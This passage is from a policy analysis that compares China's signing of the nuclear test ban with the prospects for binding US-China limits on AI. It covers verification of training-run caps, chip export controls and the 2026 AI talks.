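If the proposal did come from China, its position has changed. Under President Biden, the United States invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to its Nevada test site, and SWP reports that China and Russia declined. But the proposal also fits China's older practice of receiving invited visitors while resisting inspections it could not refuse. A host can choose what visitors see, so a tour of Lop Nor would reveal little about what happened there on a single day in 2020. It could still make future tests riskier for China, especially if visitors were allowed to leave instruments behind.

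China has also been holding Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests. Chen's supporters say China made the detention in November 2024 on spying charges, according to *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). The detention may discourage the contact between scientists that helps to resolve ambiguous signals, but it does not show that China has tested.

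The United States is trying to get better at detecting muffled explosions. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel at the Nevada site. The Energy Department said it would use the data to check its models and improve its detection methods, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Better models may help analysts reinterpret the recording of June 2020, but they cannot replace data that other stations did not collect. The experiment also shows that a state may have a lawful reason to set off a large explosion in a tunnel at its nuclear test site.

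### More warheads without new tests

China's arsenal has grown in recent years from about 300 warheads to 600, according to SWP's estimate of August 2026. SWP cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035, and DiNanno expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Either forecast would require China to add about 100 warheads a year.

This growth does not break the test ban, which restricts new warhead designs but not the number of warheads. China has now roughly doubled its force, which Johnston thought it was technically able to do in the mid-1990s. If Zhang's account of the last tests is right, China had two light warhead designs to build from.

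The growth weakens Gallagher's explanation that China signed because its leaders wanted only a modest force for retaliation. If that was their view in 1996, their successors seem to have changed it or to think that retaliation now requires many more weapons. American missile defences and more accurate conventional weapons could explain part of the increase. The growth fits more easily with Wu's view that China accepted the ban because it left room to strengthen its forces later.

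The ban matters more for new kinds of weapon that China might want. Rodgers and Bermudez cite a US Defense Department assessment that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. If such a weapon needs a design outside the range that China tested before 1996, engineers could not be confident in it without new tests. The treaty allows China's arsenal to grow, but a larger and more varied arsenal may give China more reason to test than it had when it signed.

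### How binding the commitment was

China has almost certainly kept to the ban at yields others can detect. The monitoring network would probably have picked up an explosion above about 500 tons, unless China muffled it well, and nobody has produced evidence of one. China has gone 30 years without openly testing a full-size warhead, while India, Pakistan and North Korea tested, the US Senate rejected the treaty and Russia withdrew its ratification. China's commitment has held without inspections or a treaty in force, though it was easier to keep because China had finished its warhead designs.

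If China has complied fully, fear of blame cannot be the only reason, because small muffled tests would have been useful and China could have expected to get away with them. It may also have wanted to keep its word, judged that the tests were not worth the risk of provoking American ones, or been satisfied with the warheads it had. Full compliance would support Gallagher's claim that China honours agreements even when it has an incentive to break them.

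If China has carried out small secret tests, the commitment still limited what it could learn. A 400-ton test has less than half a per cent of the 95-kiloton yield that Zhang attributes to one of China's last new warheads, and it could not prove that a two-stage weapon works at full strength. China would also have gone to considerable trouble to hide the tests, which suggests that it still cared about being blamed. Such secrecy would be consistent with social influence or outside pressure having restrained China, because both affect only conduct that others can see. The 1996 signature would then have bound China roughly as far as other states could check.

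A single accident would reveal much less about China's intentions than a series of tests would, and the public evidence concerns one event at most. American officials could strengthen their case by publishing the dates of other suspected tests, so that seismologists outside the government could search the seismic records.

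## What could bring China to accept binding AI limits

As of December 2026, no treaty restricts what China may train, build or deploy in AI. China and the United States have begun talks on the risks of AI, and in November their leaders reached an understanding about its military use, but neither government has accepted a binding limit. China signed the test ban only after several conditions were in place, and those conditions help show what is missing for AI.

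### China's position on AI rules

China set out a public position on global AI rules in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks under the United Nations on an international body to govern AI and opposed attempts to hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and to keep a few countries and companies from monopolising the technology. Neither proposal set a limit on what AI a state or company may train.

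In September 2026 a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether dialogue between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that the governance system should be fair and equitable, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

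China took a similar position on nuclear weapons, preferring broad principles and universal bodies to deals among a few powers. But in 1982 it said what the superpowers would have to do before it stopped testing. It has made no comparable public offer on AI, so other governments cannot tell what would bring it to accept a limit.

### The talks of 2026

The current AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese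 counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington a few days later and said at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". President Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that Trump still opposed guardrails, and contrasted it with Xi's apparent openness to some boundaries. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China's account of the talks also mentioned jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI.

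At the summit, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither statement contains a limit on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, nevertheless saw the summit's working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

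Both governments expected another round of the dialogue in November. On 8 October a reporter asked when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the talks were still due, and officials had not publicly said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether a separate round then took place, and no agreed text from one is public.

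### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

Bessent gave two descriptions of the agreement's scope. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow it to do so once a commander had approved the operation.

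The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

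In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more of what armed forces do, but it too is a political understanding that either side could drop without breaking a treaty. Each side also gives up little by agreeing to it, since few generals would want software to start a major operation without them.

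On the day he met Xi, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that the United States would not allow regulation to "control and stifle" AI. The reports differ on one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. If Anadolu's wording is right, he was rejecting international rules in particular. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes his position that way.

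### Six conditions from 1996

The table lists six conditions that were present when China signed the test ban. The second column gives the explanation for China's signing that depends most on each condition, though several conditions matter to more than one explanation.

| Condition in 1996 | Explanation that needs it most | What would meet it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The other leading powers had already stopped | China's own approach, as Gallagher describes it | American developers halt or cap their largest training runs |
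| A broad audience, including developing countries, demanded the limit | Status and social pressure | Most developing countries ask for limits as well as access |
| China had reached a level it thought sufficient | Material interests | China's leaders decide that still more capable models are not worth the cost or the risk |
| The rule was the same for all | China's own approach | One threshold for every state able to reach it |
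| Others could check compliance without wide access to secret sites | China's own approach, as Wu describes it | Monitoring that measures a training run without revealing the model or the data |
| A ministry at home argued for it | Status and social pressure | A body with technical staff, a stake in the limit and access to the leaders |

### Who stops first

When China pledged in October 1993 to help conclude a test ban, the other four recognised nuclear powers had all paused testing. The leading American AI companies, by contrast, are still training larger models, and their government wants them to stay ahead. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that keeping this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

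If Gallagher is right that China signed because the superpowers had begun to restrain themselves, China has no reason to be the first to accept limits on AI. The status explanation also predicts little pressure on China today, because the United States refuses AI limits too, whereas by the summer of 1996 China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons.

The test ban also gives American officials a reason not to go first in limiting AI. China used the other powers' pause in testing to finish its most important warheads. An American pause in AI could likewise give Chinese developers time to catch up, and they might need much less than three years.

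The US Congress dealt with a similar worry in 1992 by prohibiting American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested first. An American limit on AI training could include the same kind of condition, holding US developers below a certain level as long as no Chinese developer exceeded it. This would give China an example to follow, and China would lose the benefit of American restraint if one of its developers exceeded the limit. It would work only if the United States could detect such a training run, which is much harder than detecting a full-size nuclear test.

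### What developing countries are asking for

By 1996 developing countries had been demanding an end to nuclear tests for four decades. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt in April 1954, weeks after fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Testing exposed these countries to some of its danger without giving them any of its benefits.

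Many of them mostly want access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping countries build their own AI capabilities. China has kept courting these countries. At the November 2026 summit, Xi promised $20 million for regional cooperation and for new institutions in areas including digital technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

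Johnston's theory applies only if an audience praises the state for accepting a limit and blames it for refusing. The audience that matters most to China currently praises it for spreading AI. A cap on the most advanced models could even hurt China's standing if developing countries saw it as an agreement between two rich powers to keep the best systems for themselves.

Other governments already have some basis for pressing China to accept limits on AI. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, India, Kenya and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Xi has also told two summits that AI must stay under human control. In 1996 China's past calls for disarmament made it awkward to refuse the test ban. Its statements on human control could have the same effect, but only after other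 governments propose a specific limit. A serious accident that harmed people in many countries would probably do more than any declaration to prompt such a proposal, as fallout from nuclear testing in 1954 did for the test ban.

### How much AI is enough

The material explanation holds only if China had the warheads it needed by 1996. A state that wants nuclear weapons only to retaliate can estimate how many it needs and how light they must be. It can't make a similar estimate for AI, because a better model can be useful in almost any industry or military task, and its value depends partly on how good the rival's model is.

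China's leaders do not appear to think they have enough. In Shenzhen, Xi called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making such chips. He has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, but China's effort to build its own chip industry suggests that Beijing also sees a gap.

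The lack of a natural stopping point in AI development may not be a major obstacle to limits. China's weapons programme had no natural end in 1996 either, and its leaders chose to stop testing with work unfinished. They could make a similar decision about AI. One reason they might is that models well below the frontier could meet many of their domestic policy goals. A State Council plan published in August 2025 put much of its emphasis on using AI throughout the economy, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new-generation devices and software agents by 2027.

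That argument is strongest if China has roughly caught up, because a government can more easily be content with its own level when its rival cannot go higher either. It would also help if China's leaders came to see the next generation of models as a threat to their own control, a kind of danger that nuclear tests never posed to the state that carried them out. For AI, "enough" might mean the point at which leaders fear that a larger model would be dangerous to them as well, which they could reach while still behind the United States.

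### One rule for every state

The test ban applied the same prohibition to all parties, and China insisted that every state able to test must join before it took effect. An AI treaty could similarly set one threshold for all parties and list the states with enough chips to reach it, all of which would have to join before the treaty took effect. Guo's call for a fair and equitable system suggests that China would ask for similar terms.

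AI limits that applied the same rules to every country could still affect them unequally. Xiangli Sun and Wu both argued that the test ban held China back more than the states that had tested most, and a ceiling on AI could likewise preserve an American lead in data, experience and chips. China accepted that disadvantage when it signed the test ban in 1996, so a similar one would not necessarily stop it from accepting AI limits. It helped that the treaty limited new designs but left China free to build more of the weapons it already had. A cap on the largest training runs would be similar if developers could still improve and sell models below the cap.

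The test ban was also easier to agree on because zero yield was an obvious limit. Before settling on it, the nuclear powers could not agree on a threshold, because each preferred a figure that suited its own laboratories. Nobody proposes to ban all AI training, so any cap would need a threshold above zero, and negotiators would have to argue over where to set it from the start.

China's demand that so many states ratify, reflected in Annex 2, is part of the reason the test ban treaty has still not entered into force after 30 years. An AI treaty that required ratification only by states that could break its cap within a few years would be less universal but more likely to take effect.

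### Checking compliance without opening every site

China accepted a network that monitors for nuclear tests from a distance, but it fought to make on-site inspections hard to approve. Under a comparable system for AI, inspectors would have to be able to measure how much computing a developer had used without seeing what the developer had made.

To train a large model, a developer runs many thousands of chips together for weeks or months and gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations:

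operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. A forbidden training run may therefore look the same from above as a permitted use of the building, whereas seismologists can often tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake by the waves it sends out.

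*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect secret training runs or data centres and groups them by the access they need. Some are national technical means, which need no permission. Others need the consent of the inspected state, and a third group depends on special rules for the chips themselves. By that classification, the methods China would find easiest to accept also reveal the least about what a chip is doing.

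Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to learn more without exposing the model. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove that the run produced those weights and followed the rules.
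3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.

The inspector would need access to some of the chips but would not have to take away the model, the data or the training methods. Leaving those behind depends on making the record of a training run too hard to fake, a technical problem that was unsolved when Shavit wrote.

The first part may be the hardest for China to accept. In May 2025 American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should report their location. In July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to explain suspected "back doors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. If China suspects that American chips can be used to spy on it, it is unlikely to trust them to verify a treaty.

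*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, an alternative that could suit China better. Both countries could help design and build them. Such joint work would resemble the test ban's shared monitoring stations, which Sha Zukang preferred to American satellites. Baker and colleagues also consider methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers, but inspectors could put little trust in these where the state can punish anyone who talks. They conclude that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI with several overlapping methods, but that most of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating.

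The test ban's negotiators were better prepared. Scientists from many countries had been working on a shared seismic network since 1976, and they ran international trials of it before the negotiations ended. They worked in an expert group set up by the body that became the Conference on Disarmament. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects from the new dialogue could lead to similar joint work on AI, but so far it concerns how to evaluate a model, which is a different problem from detecting whether another country has secretly trained one.

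The test ban's verification system is better developed than any for AI, but it has not settled whether China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. That dispute will probably lead American legislators to demand closer inspection under an AI agreement than China accepted in 1996.

### Who would argue for a limit in Beijing

In the 1990s the Foreign Ministry had its own arms control experts and an ambassador, Sha, who could put their case to the generals. Johnston's explanation depends on such people, because foreign disapproval cannot influence leaders unless someone conveys it to them.

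The AI dialogue, by contrast, began under the Commerce Ministry's trade mechanism, with a vice premier responsible for the economy as the main Chinese negotiator. In October, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson could not or would not say when the dialogue would meet, which suggested that the ministry was not in charge. A trade official is more likely to ask what China would get in return for accepting an AI limit than how refusing one would affect its image.

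The Chinese officials who discuss AI also discuss tariffs and investment, and the US Treasury covers a similar range of issues. This could make a bargain easier than it was in 1996. There is no record that China got concessions on other issues in return for signing the test ban. But an official who trades AI restraint for better access to chips or markets will try to accept as little restraint as possible.

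Some Chinese scientists have argued for limits on safety grounds. In March 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, met Western colleagues in Beijing. They agreed on a list of "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Any ministry that wants to argue for a limit therefore has respected allies. There is no public evidence that a ministry has done so yet, but outsiders could not see the early debate on the test ban either, and the Foreign Ministry may be saying more in private than in public.

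### A cap on the largest training runs

As an illustration of what inspectors would have to look for, suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10^27 operations. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls the most advanced chip that China may buy with a licence, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer achieves 40 per cent of this speed and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

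| Length of the run | H200 chips needed | Total power | Power at each site, if ten sites share the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 975,000 | 1,370 megawatts | 137 megawatts |
| 90 days | 325,000 | 455 megawatts | 46 megawatts |
| One year | 80,000 | 112 megawatts | 11 megawatts |

A developer in a hurry would need as much electricity as a large power station produces, which would be very hard to hide. One that could wait a year and spread the work over ten sites would need only 11 megawatts at each, less than many ordinary data centres use. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because the chips must keep exchanging results, and distance between sites slows the run down. A nuclear explosion cannot be spread over months or across sites, which is one reason the test ban is easier to monitor.

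#### Who would have to stop

A cap on the size of AI training runs would suit China better than the test ban did if it were set either between the largest American and Chinese runs or above both. In the first case, American developers would have to stop scaling up at once, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the cap. In the second, nobody would have to stop at first, but the American lead would shrink as China approached the cap.

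The United States would prefer a cap that kept China at a lower level, but China would see that as a repeat of the 1963 treaty, which it called a fraud. An American government would accept the same cap for both countries only if it feared larger training runs more than Chinese parity. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he does not, though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

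#### What inspectors could visit

A workable treaty might require each state to declare every data centre above a certain power, for example 10 megawatts. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and attach monitoring devices to a random sample. They would use satellite images, electricity records and chip sales to look for undeclared sites. Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to inspect, because China and the United States would probably each refuse entry to some of theirs.

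Unlike the nuclear test ban, the treaty would also need a procedure for lowering its cap, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^27 operations what had taken eight times as many two years earlier. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress but not stop it, and each reduction would reopen the argument over whom it favoured.

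#### Why chip controls matter

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its best AI chips to China. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also says the move came days before Trump's speech.

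China already complains that such controls hold back its companies. To Chinese officials, a cap proposed alongside the controls would look like two limits on China and one on the United States, and they could reasonably ask why they should accept it. American restrictions were a less direct obstacle in 1996. The United States also refused China most military technology then, but China could test its warheads without American parts.

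The controls also make verification harder. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry. Foreign governments cannot use sales records to count chips made and installed in China. If Chinese companies can no longer rent chips abroad, they will do more of their training at home, where other states are less likely to see it.

The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for a cap, which would be the clearest side payment in this comparison. But more chips would increase the capability that the treaty is meant to limit. William Perry's 1994 suggestion of sharing computer simulation raised the same problem on a smaller scale. One solution would be to sell the chips only to declared data centres that accepted monitoring. China would get computing power for its economy, and other states would get evidence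 about how it used much of that power. China seems unlikely to accept American chips on those terms after its complaint about back doors, and it will become less likely to do so as Chinese chips improve.

### The commercial value of AI

No company made money from nuclear tests, and even the peaceful explosions that China defended had no proven economic value. Companies already earn large sums from AI, and China's leaders expect it to support growth for decades. For a strict AI limit, C in the status explanation's inequality would include substantial economic growth as well as military capability, so approval and material rewards would have to outweigh much more than they did in 1996.

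The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent for binding AI limits. It covers a large commercial industry, yet China joined early and admitted inspectors to its chemical plants. China could do this because the treaty bans a use of chemicals that had almost no commercial value and allows the industry's other work. An AI treaty could try to do the same, for example by banning the training of models to design biological weapons. But general skill in biology also makes a model more useful to someone who wants a weapon, and a developer can't remove the dangerous ability without losing some of the general skill.

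A cap on training would restrict commercial uses less selectively, although it would affect only the few developers able to afford the largest runs. China could enforce it at home more easily than many governments could, because it already requires companies to submit public AI services for a security assessment. It would have more trouble with a limit on releasing models, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best systems. Anyone can copy published weights, and no government can recall them. Publishing them also helps China build goodwill in developing countries.

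### Limits that ask for less

A rule about how AI is used could avoid several of these difficulties. A treaty saying that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons would not require anyone to stop training AI models, would apply equally to all countries and would require China to give up almost nothing. The leaders of China and the United States have already endorsed the principle. Compliance would be hard to verify, because no satellite or monitoring device can show whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. States might still accept the rule without verification, since each has its own reasons to keep it.

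A binding duty to report serious AI incidents would be another modest step. The two governments have agreed on a channel but not on what they must send through it. If they defined a serious incident and promised to report every one within a fixed time, each would learn whether the other kept a small commitment. The duty would not itself limit AI, because it would not restrict training, building or deployment.

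China could also begin by pledging to agree to limits by a set date. Its 1993 pledge on the test ban set a date three years away, which left time to prepare. A similar pledge on AI might commit China and the United States to finish negotiating a cap by a certain year and to work together on monitoring in the meantime. The delay would give Chinese developers time to get closer to the frontier, which would help to persuade Beijing but would alarm Washington. The two countries' leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments publish the same wording on human control of military AI there, China will have publicly confirmed a commitment that is so far known mainly from Bessent's account.
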